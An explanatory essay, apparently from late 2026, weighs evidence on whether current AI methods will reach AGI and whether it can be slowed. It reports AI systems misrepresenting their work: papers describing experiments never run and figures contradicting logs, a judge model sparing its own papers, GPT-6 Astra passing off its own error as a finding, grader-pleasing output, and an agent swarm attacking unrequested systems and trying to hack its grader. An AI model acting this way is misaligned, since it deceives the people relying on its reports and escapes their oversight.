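Critics infer that present methods may produce superhuman mathematicians and programmers but stall in other fields. A Carnegie Mellon University experiment supports them. Specialists from US national laboratories set nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. The systems had powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. According to Inc. Russia, about 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed checks of scientific integrity. Most often, the systems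 described work they hadn't done, and some gave figures that contradicted their own logs. Extra time didn't help. One system averaged 19.5 hours per problem and did badly, while the best, GPT-6 Astra, typically took 1.3 hours.

GPT-6 Astra, which was also the judge, found no violations in 11 of its own papers but found violations in every paper from six of the other systems. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the ranking is less reliable than the general finding that systems able to prove theorems often invent results when nothing prevents it.

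Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more hopeful. According to Axios, he told a conference around the start of September that much of science combines engineering with mathematics, and that models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields within 12 months. Developers can also make more work checkable. Fermat's Last Theorem already had a proof, for example, and Anthropic says its new contribution is a version that a machine can verify. For work that no program can verify, such as an essay or a business plan, developers can have another AI mark the answers against a list of criteria.

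But a model trained this way may learn to produce whatever earns a high grade. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Every, a 30-person company, tested the model before its release. Nobody there who tried it switched back to it, and the team thought its writing had got worse.

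Differences in how easily work can be checked explain the uneven progress of 2026 well. They don't establish a limit on progress, though, because models are also getting better at work that only people can judge.

### Work that an employer would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators rather than a program compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, which means AI still failed at about five projects in six.

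Such projects come with a clear brief and most of the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores on the index wouldn't mean AI could do a digital job from start to finish.

Epoch AI has therefore tested whether AI can do its staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI several of his own tasks and counted one as complete only if he would want to use the result. Epoch AI explains that one task was to rebuild the web interface for the GATE model, which has more than forty parameters. AI failed every task. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the organisation extended the test in October to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another's work.

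The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* why this still counts as failure. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A supervisor would have had to catch the error and redo much of the work to avoid publishing something false.

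In November Epoch AI tested six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard for employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

October's average of 65% doesn't measure how close AI is to automating the work. If a task has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 98% per criterion, it meets them all in two attempts out of three. A model can therefore improve for years without completing a task, then take it over quite suddenly. This has already happened once at Epoch AI, which dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

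Even so, "none of six" is strong evidence against the claim that AGI has already arrived. Results from ShellBench, a November test in which AI agents handle emails, calendars and bills, are further evidence against it. The test runs each task three times, and UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In 79.5% of attempts at one task, agents failed to allow for a child who needed collecting from school.

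Low scores on AI tests may not last long. GDPx tests AI on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. When *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the test on 2 November, the best model scored 12%. GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by 26 November, though *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. It scored 37.6% in the alignment section, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data.

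### Learning from experience

A person who starts a job makes mistakes, is corrected and improves, whereas a language model mostly stops learning when its training ends. It can use the information available during a task, but the network doesn't change, so nothing carries over to the next session unless someone has saved notes.

Training also takes an enormous amount of text. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on little data, estimate that a child has encountered fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much.

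Children also learn from what they see, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated that by the age of four a child has been awake for 16,000 hours and taken in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes. That is roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times the text used to train a large language model. Much of it is repetitive, but a child does not lack data. Evolution has also shaped the brain before a child starts learning, so it may be fairer to ask how quickly a model learns something new after training.

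François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. His foundation, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small game worlds without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the aim. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is

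(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes ten times as many actions therefore gets 1%, which makes blind trial and error nearly worthless.

People could solve every game, but no leading model scored even 1%. Chollet said that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. It took six months. These are the best scores of the two strongest models under ARC Prize's two sets of conditions:

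| Model | Keeps only its own notes | Keeps its full working record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100.0% |

The right-hand column shows results with OpenAI's software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. With this software, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI.

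The scores largely answer the objection that AI can't learn unfamiliar things from little experience, but not the objection about lasting learning. The model did much worse when it had to decide for itself what to write down, although the difference between the columns shrank from 37 points to 30 in about two months. Each game also lasts only one session, so ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model can remember something for months, the way a person remembers that a client hates phone calls.

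ARC Prize calls the result a step change but doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike real life, have fixed rules and clear endings. ARC Prize's next tests may cover open-ended innovation.

Some systems do adjust to each new problem after training. In the foundation's 2026 contest, the winner on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) credits symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. The winning system's makers report in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* that it ran on open-source AI without internet access. Learning a profession takes far more than adapting to a visual puzzle for a few minutes, but such adaptation means that learning after training is a matter of degree.

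### Physical skill

A common argument is that tasks that are easy for people, such as making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen, are hard for AI. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. A robot that fails that often would be useless in a home, and a simulation leaves out worn joints, wet floors and pets.

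Progress is quick, however. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulated test with a two-armed robot, while its immediate predecessor scored 27.6%, Hindustan Times reports. Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on another robotics test, Ember-0, about twice the previous record, according to thezvi.

How much robotics matters depends on the definition of AGI. The standard in the AI Impacts surveys, high-level machine intelligence, includes physical work, but LEAP and Mollick leave it out. Someone forecasting AI for office work can ignore robots. Robotics is still relevant to whether present methods are general, and the evidence from 2026 favours the view that they are.

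### Researchers who want a new approach

LeCun, Chollet and Gary Marcus have long said that language models alone won't lead to AGI, and many of their colleagues agreed in the 2025 AAAI survey. But the three favor different alternatives and have responded to different evidence.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop "world models", AI that learns how the world behaves mainly from video and other sensory data. His design predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next, and leaves out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. He regards language models as useful products but a dead end for human-level AI. One of his older arguments is that they produce one token at a time, so errors pile up. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

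(1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer.

The Riemann proof shows the flaw in this argument. With one uncorrected error per million lines, a proof of 17.4 million lines would have about a 1 in 36 million chance of being flawless. Yet the proof passed, because a system that can detect its errors can go back and fix them. The formula may still describe long work in which nobody notices a mistake until much later, so LeCun's argument is now mainly a version of the argument about checkable answers. His point about the physical world has weakened as language models have improved at controlling robots.

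Chollet is best known for saying in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because it drew money and attention to language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated the remark in October as a criticism of the industry, but it is a poor guide to his current views. He reviewed the ARC Prize Foundation's September analysis, which calls GPT-6 Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation. He hasn't accepted that language models are enough, but because of his own test, the dispute is now about open-ended work.

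Marcus's *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling* (May 2026) still argued for world models and for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and programs. Either side can claim the autumn's results, because language models produced them but the proofs went through a symbolic checker. GPT-6 Astra also wrote its own maze solvers and simulators for each game when ARC Prize let it run code. Marcus can fairly call this a hybrid, though developers got there by training a bigger network and giving it tools, which he didn't expect to work so well.

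Purely symbolic AI remains far behind neural models, but it is much cheaper. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program without a neural network that scores 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 a puzzle. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.50 a puzzle. Case and Danger also combined their program with the previous year's winning neural system and scored 31.53% in the contest, so the two approaches seem to solve different puzzles.

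Suppose the critics are right that something is missing. New approaches also arrive, and developers quickly absorb them, as they did with reasoning models in 2024. If useful breakthroughs come at random, once every four years on average, the chance of getting enough of them within five years depends on how many AGI needs:

| Breakthroughs needed | Chance within five years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 36% |
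| 4 | 4% |

The rate is invented, and AI that helps with research might raise it. But the date depends heavily on how many new ideas are needed, and critics rarely estimate how many.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue instead in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. In their account, researchers develop better methods, companies turn these into products, people start using the products, and organisations finally rearrange their work around them. These stages move at different speeds, and the last is the slowest.

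Their historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the work. Safety rules slow adoption further in fields such as medicine, where a mistake can kill.

The two have since defended and clarified the argument. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) denies that AI's effects will jump when it crosses some threshold of ability, so businesses would learn nothing useful from a company's announcement of AGI. In a guide to their essay later that year, they stressed that "normal" didn't mean minor. In November 2025, they co-wrote an article for Asterisk magazine with members of the team behind *AI 2027*. Both sides expected AI to reach maximum scores on most existing benchmarks soon, and agreed that AI would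 be a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed and wouldn't be one afterwards. That concession leaves open whether and when such AI will come.

In their least successful prediction about ability, they doubted that AI would meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events. AI systems have since matched superforecasters and won the Metaculus Cup, so that prediction looks much less likely to hold, though it isn't clearly wrong yet.

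AI use has spread quickly, but US productivity growth has not surged and unemployment remains low. Portfolio's *Kudarcot vallanak az irodai munkát előnyben részesítő cégek* (2026) summarises a report by the recruitment company Adecco, which found that 74% of workers worldwide use an AI assistant, up from 64% in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that US output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the past two years. US unemployment was 4.0% in November.

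Those averages hide signs of trouble. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated in November that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, because employers had not hired people rather than because they had dismissed them. AI is one possible cause. Portfolio cites a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25, especially in customer service and software development, but adds that companies that had cut junior posts are now reopening them.

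None of this is strong evidence of what AI can do. At the end of 2025, people did about 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help. If AI cut the time for those tasks by 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the economy would need 1.7% fewer hours for the same output. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.6 points a year to productivity growth, which a change in interest rates or energy prices could hide. Hong and colleagues add that large improvements in an AI may save little time while a person still has to check and repair its work. Timing matters too, since a model released in November can't have affected output in the summer.

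Strong economic figures can be misleading in the same way. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because companies were building data centres. They would have built these whether or not the AI turned out to be useful.

However, slow adoption can explain a lack of productivity gains for only so long. Companies had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit of electric motors, but an AI that learned a job as a new employee does could fit into a company as it is. If developers sold an AI that they said could do this, cheaply and for several years, and productivity hardly moved, the most likely explanation would be that it couldn't do the job.

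### Evidence that would change the argument

Each side's view has consequences that people could check by about the end of 2028:

| Subject | Against the view that present methods are enough | Against the view that they aren't |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting learning | Models still lose what they learned in earlier sessions unless people maintain notes for them | A model works in one post for months, improves when colleagues correct it and keeps the improvement |
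| Work that needs judgment | Scores on tests like Epoch AI's stop rising while scores on checkable tasks continue to rise | Models meet the standard for employees on nearly all such tasks |
| Science | AI papers still contain invented results when no program can check them | Independent human judges accept most AI papers on open problems |
| Physical skill | Success in simulation doesn't carry over to unfamiliar rooms | A general-purpose model does ordinary housework in homes it has never seen |
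| Rival designs | A system built on other principles overtakes language models | Well-funded rivals fall further behind |

More theorems proved by AI would change few minds, because critics no longer need to deny that AI can do mathematics. A failure in 2027 wouldn't settle much either, because ARC-AGI-3 went quickly from almost impossible to solved. The hardest result to interpret would be an AGI built from a language model that relied on a new kind of memory or a built-in world model. Its developers would call it an extension of present methods, while LeCun would call it a replacement for them, so any bet on the question would first need to specify how such a system would count.

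## Would AGI arrive sooner or later, whatever people decided?

Someone can distrust every published date for AGI and still believe that it is bound to come. The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain is a physical object, so a machine with general intelligence is possible.
2. Research will continue unless civilisation fails.
3. The rewards are so large that somebody will always pursue them.
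4. Somebody will therefore build AGI.

The argument doesn't rely on language models or scaling laws, so it would still hold if present methods failed completely. It also gives no date. Borretti (2026) argues in *On Inevitability* that almost anything may happen over the whole future of humanity, and that people slip from "it will happen eventually" to "we may as well do it now". Nobody treats the certainty of death as a reason to die today. He suggests attaching a number of years to such claims, so that "5-inevitable" would mean bound to happen within five years. The argument above could at best show that AGI is inevitable over some very long period.

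### A claimed proof that AGI is infeasible

The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but not that engineers can find a way to build it in the time they have. The philosopher Jerry Fodor remarked that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) quote him in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they present what they call a proof that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is infeasible.

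They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can draw error-free examples of how people behave in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, slightly more often than chance would produce:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation *s*, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in that situation. The number *n* is the length of the situation's description in bits. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. She also doesn't have to succeed every time.

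The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives inputs labelled yes or no, is promised that one of two cases holds, and must say which. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard, so nearly all experts believe that no fast method can solve it. But if Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true. Her method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, so she can't have one if the experts are right.

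A problem that is infeasible in general can be easy when it is small. If the work doubled with every extra bit, 30 bits would take about a billion steps, but 100 bits would take about 10³⁰, five times as many as in the largest training run that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030. Van Rooij and colleagues call today's systems "decoys" and conclude that any AI made in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

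*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the argument. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern, whereas human behaviour is highly structured, as when people's chess moves obey the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail at Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

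Guerzhoy also applies this reasoning to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", the proof would show that nobody can feasibly train a program to recognise the pictures. But researchers trained such a program in 2012. They succeeded because their neural network had a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn the kinds of pattern that photographs contain.

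He considers a possible repair. People can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so perhaps some human behaviour is as hard to learn as an arbitrary pattern. But learning may become easy if the examples include people's written working. If they leave it out, the task may become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key.

Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. The theorem is also limited because Ingenia has to imitate people, while an AGI only has to match what they can achieve. For example, the best chess programs beat all humans but play quite unlike them.

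Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger case against the word "inevitable". Saying that the search for AGI is bound to succeed requires a method that will find it in a realistic time, and nobody has proved that such a method exists. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no such proof. The evidence that people can build AGI in practice therefore has to come from the progress of AI systems, and it is strong for many abilities but weak for others, such as lasting memory.

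### Could a ban last?

History supports the second premise. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to cut most of its funding for AI research, but ten years later the government started a large new programme. A ban would have to last through every change of government and every new temptation to abandon it.

That sounds hopeless if the risk of collapse stays constant. A worldwide ban with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a chance of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of lasting a century. But people can also get used to a ban. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth every year, the chance that the ban never collapses is

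(1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.045) × (1 − 0.0405) × … ≈ 60%

Even if somebody always wants to build AGI, it may never be built. The yearly chance of success might fall quickly enough to keep the total chance over time well below 100%. But the yearly chance could also rise, because better algorithms and cheaper chips would make a ban easier to break.

### Technologies that people gave up

Human reproductive cloning is the clearest case in which norms and law held a technology back. Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. Many countries then outlawed cloning people, and scientists widely condemned it, partly because of the danger to mother and child. Researchers in Shanghai announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so cloning a person is probably technically possible, but nobody has credibly reported doing it.

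The reward for cloning a person is small, though. Infertile couples have other ways to have children, and a cloned baby gives no country an economic or military advantage. One person can also break a norm that everyone else still follows. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, although scientists broadly agreed that nobody should do so yet. A court sent him to prison for three years. A single violation matters more with AGI, because the first system might be enough to change the world. But one scientist with a small team can't train a leading AI model.

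Supersonic passenger flight ended mainly because of cost. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service. They burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and too few people would pay to save a few hours on a long journey. An American ban on civil supersonic flights over land, imposed in 1973 because of the noise, made the economics worse. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, and at least one company is developing a new supersonic airliner, so supersonic passenger flight may only have been delayed.

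Nuclear power offered much more, but some countries still rejected it. Austrians voted narrowly in 1978 not to switch on a plant they had already built, Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three in 2023. In these countries, laws backed by public fear of accidents stopped nuclear power. In the United States, where it remained legal, high construction costs did more to stop new plants, though safety rules added to those costs.

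Borretti argues that societies will give up great economic benefits for safety, and his example is nuclear power, which he calls "effectively illegal everywhere". But about 30 countries run reactors, and China is building many more. The countries that gave up nuclear power also had alternatives, such as coal, gas, wind and imported electricity. Their example shows that a rich country can refuse a valuable technology, but not that every country will.

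None of these rewards comes close to what people expect from AGI. Workers worldwide earn very roughly $50 trillion a year, and a machine that could do nearly all cognitive work would compete for a large share of that. It might also give its owner a decisive military advantage. Borretti, who writes mainly about superintelligence, replies that people wouldn't enjoy the wealth, because they would lose control of the machines that produced it. He may be right, but investors and governments act on the rewards they expect, so his argument can hold them back only if they believe it.

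### Rivals who might agree to stop

The third premise is stronger when rivals fear each other. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes four ways a race to AGI could end: an agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the rivals destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. As long as one side is committed to racing, the others feel they have to keep going.

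Whether they could stop together depends on how much each would gain by winning. The values in this table are invented:

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 4 | 0 |
| We continue | 2 | 1 |

If the rival stops with probability *q*, stopping is worth 4q to us and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. We should therefore stop if we think *q* is above one-third. Inspections help by making each side more confident that the other has stopped.

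If we instead expect to control the AGI and dominate our rival, the 2 becomes a 5, and continuing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Inspections can still help, but only if the rival would notice our cheating and resume in time. Cheating would then get us 1 instead of 5, while keeping the agreement would get us 4.

Borretti sees the first version. He argues that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and that neither side wants to destroy itself. Trump seems to see the second. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, he said there would be a winner and a loser and "you're probably not going to have a second place".

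States have limited dangerous technologies before, most successfully when they could check on one another. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors watch the destruction of 2,692 missiles, but it collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it.

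Agreements have also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Borretti points out that Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all once wanted the bomb. He thinks AI should be easier to contain because only two companies lead the field. Both are in the same city, he says, and they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. He leaves out Google DeepMind, but even with a few more companies, inspectors would have far fewer places to watch than if anyone could build AGI in a basement.

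Large data centres are hard to hide, so governments could probably verify a limit on the computing power used in training. Algorithms are much harder to inspect. If their efficiency triples every year, as it did in the early 2020s, a fixed limit allows three times as much effective compute each year, and an AGI that needed 1,000 times the amount allowed at the start would come within the limit after a little over six years. The limit would probably also slow progress in algorithms, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Even so, a fixed limit would mainly delay AGI, and governments would have to keep tightening it to prevent AGI altogether.

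### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to let AI developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together, according to Quartz (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that slowing down "would likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively. It also warns that the company had understated the barriers to controlling the technology.

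On 12 September Amodei, the company's head, went further and called for the industry to slow down. He cited AI's growing role in its own development and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

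His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree to limit the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research. He had not supported the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, because he thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

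Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and in September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold while it added safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

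Governments did less about the pace. At the end of September, Trump and six technology executives signed an accord under which companies promise internal safety controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. None of these limits how fast a company can advance. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that nobody can enforce it in court. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help the two countries build trust but doesn't let either inspect the other.

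Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill is broad enough to cover existing systems. Congress hasn't passed the bill. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

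Meanwhile, development accelerated. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast from August to October as it had before. Amodei published his appeal in the middle of that period, as ETV Bharat notes.

At the end of November, Amodei proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves AI, and announced first steps by Anthropic. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected the measures to cost much.

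In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, compares the race to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer. He assumes that Anthropic might need six more generations of models to get from the start of runaway self-improvement to a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would delay this by at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by at most 12 to 18 months, about what Amodei hoped to gain in September. The actual delays could be shorter because Anthropic could keep using its older models for research during each wait.

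Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to race. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but also speeds everyone up. If he and his rivals respond to one another in this way, the claim that "somebody else will build it anyway" partly describes their own conduct.

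In 2026, two leading companies delayed their own training, which is evidence against the claim that nobody can slow AI down. But the delays lasted only weeks, and neither Congress nor the White House set a limit on the pace. A forecaster can reasonably expect no serious slowdown in 2027, but that is a prediction about politics as well as technology.

### Forecasts that leave out human choice

In its August update, the AI Futures Project admits that it had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed that there would be no slowdowns. The project decided that all its forecasts would from then on assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, because it thought this more informative than trying to estimate how likely various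 slowdowns are.

It is sensible to keep the technical forecast separate from predictions about policy. Forecasters can't work out what Congress will do from how quickly AI can improve. A forecast that assumed politicians would act might also lead them to think they didn't need to. Keeping the two separate lets the team use its model to estimate how much a particular policy, such as cutting the computing power available for AI development, would delay AGI.

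But the condition is easy to leave out. Thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes two statements about the November forecasts. Lifland wrote that an AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Kokotajlo wrote, without that condition, that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Someone who sees only Kokotajlo's statement might conclude that it is too late to do anything. Yet Lifland, in the same announcement, called a pause or substantial slowdown incredibly urgent, which would make no sense if he thought arrival in 2027 was unavoidable.

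Readers who want an unconditional date have to estimate the chance of a slowdown themselves, and that chance probably depends on how close AGI is. In an invented example, AGI has a 50% chance of being technically feasible by 2028, and otherwise it isn't feasible before 2040. If it is feasible by 2028, there is a 40% chance that alarming incidents lead governments to delay it past that year. If it isn't, the chance of a slowdown is only 10%. The chance of AGI by 2028 is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Using the average chance of a slowdown, 25%, would give 37.5%. In general, a forecast of very early AGI needs a larger correction if danger makes people more cautious.

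A conditional forecast can also be hard to score. If 2027 ends without an AI that can replace human researchers, but Anthropic has waited six weeks and OpenAI has paused a training run, the forecasters could say that their condition was not met. Critics could reply that such short delays were not "substantial". The forecasters could avoid this argument by stating now how long a delay would void the forecast.
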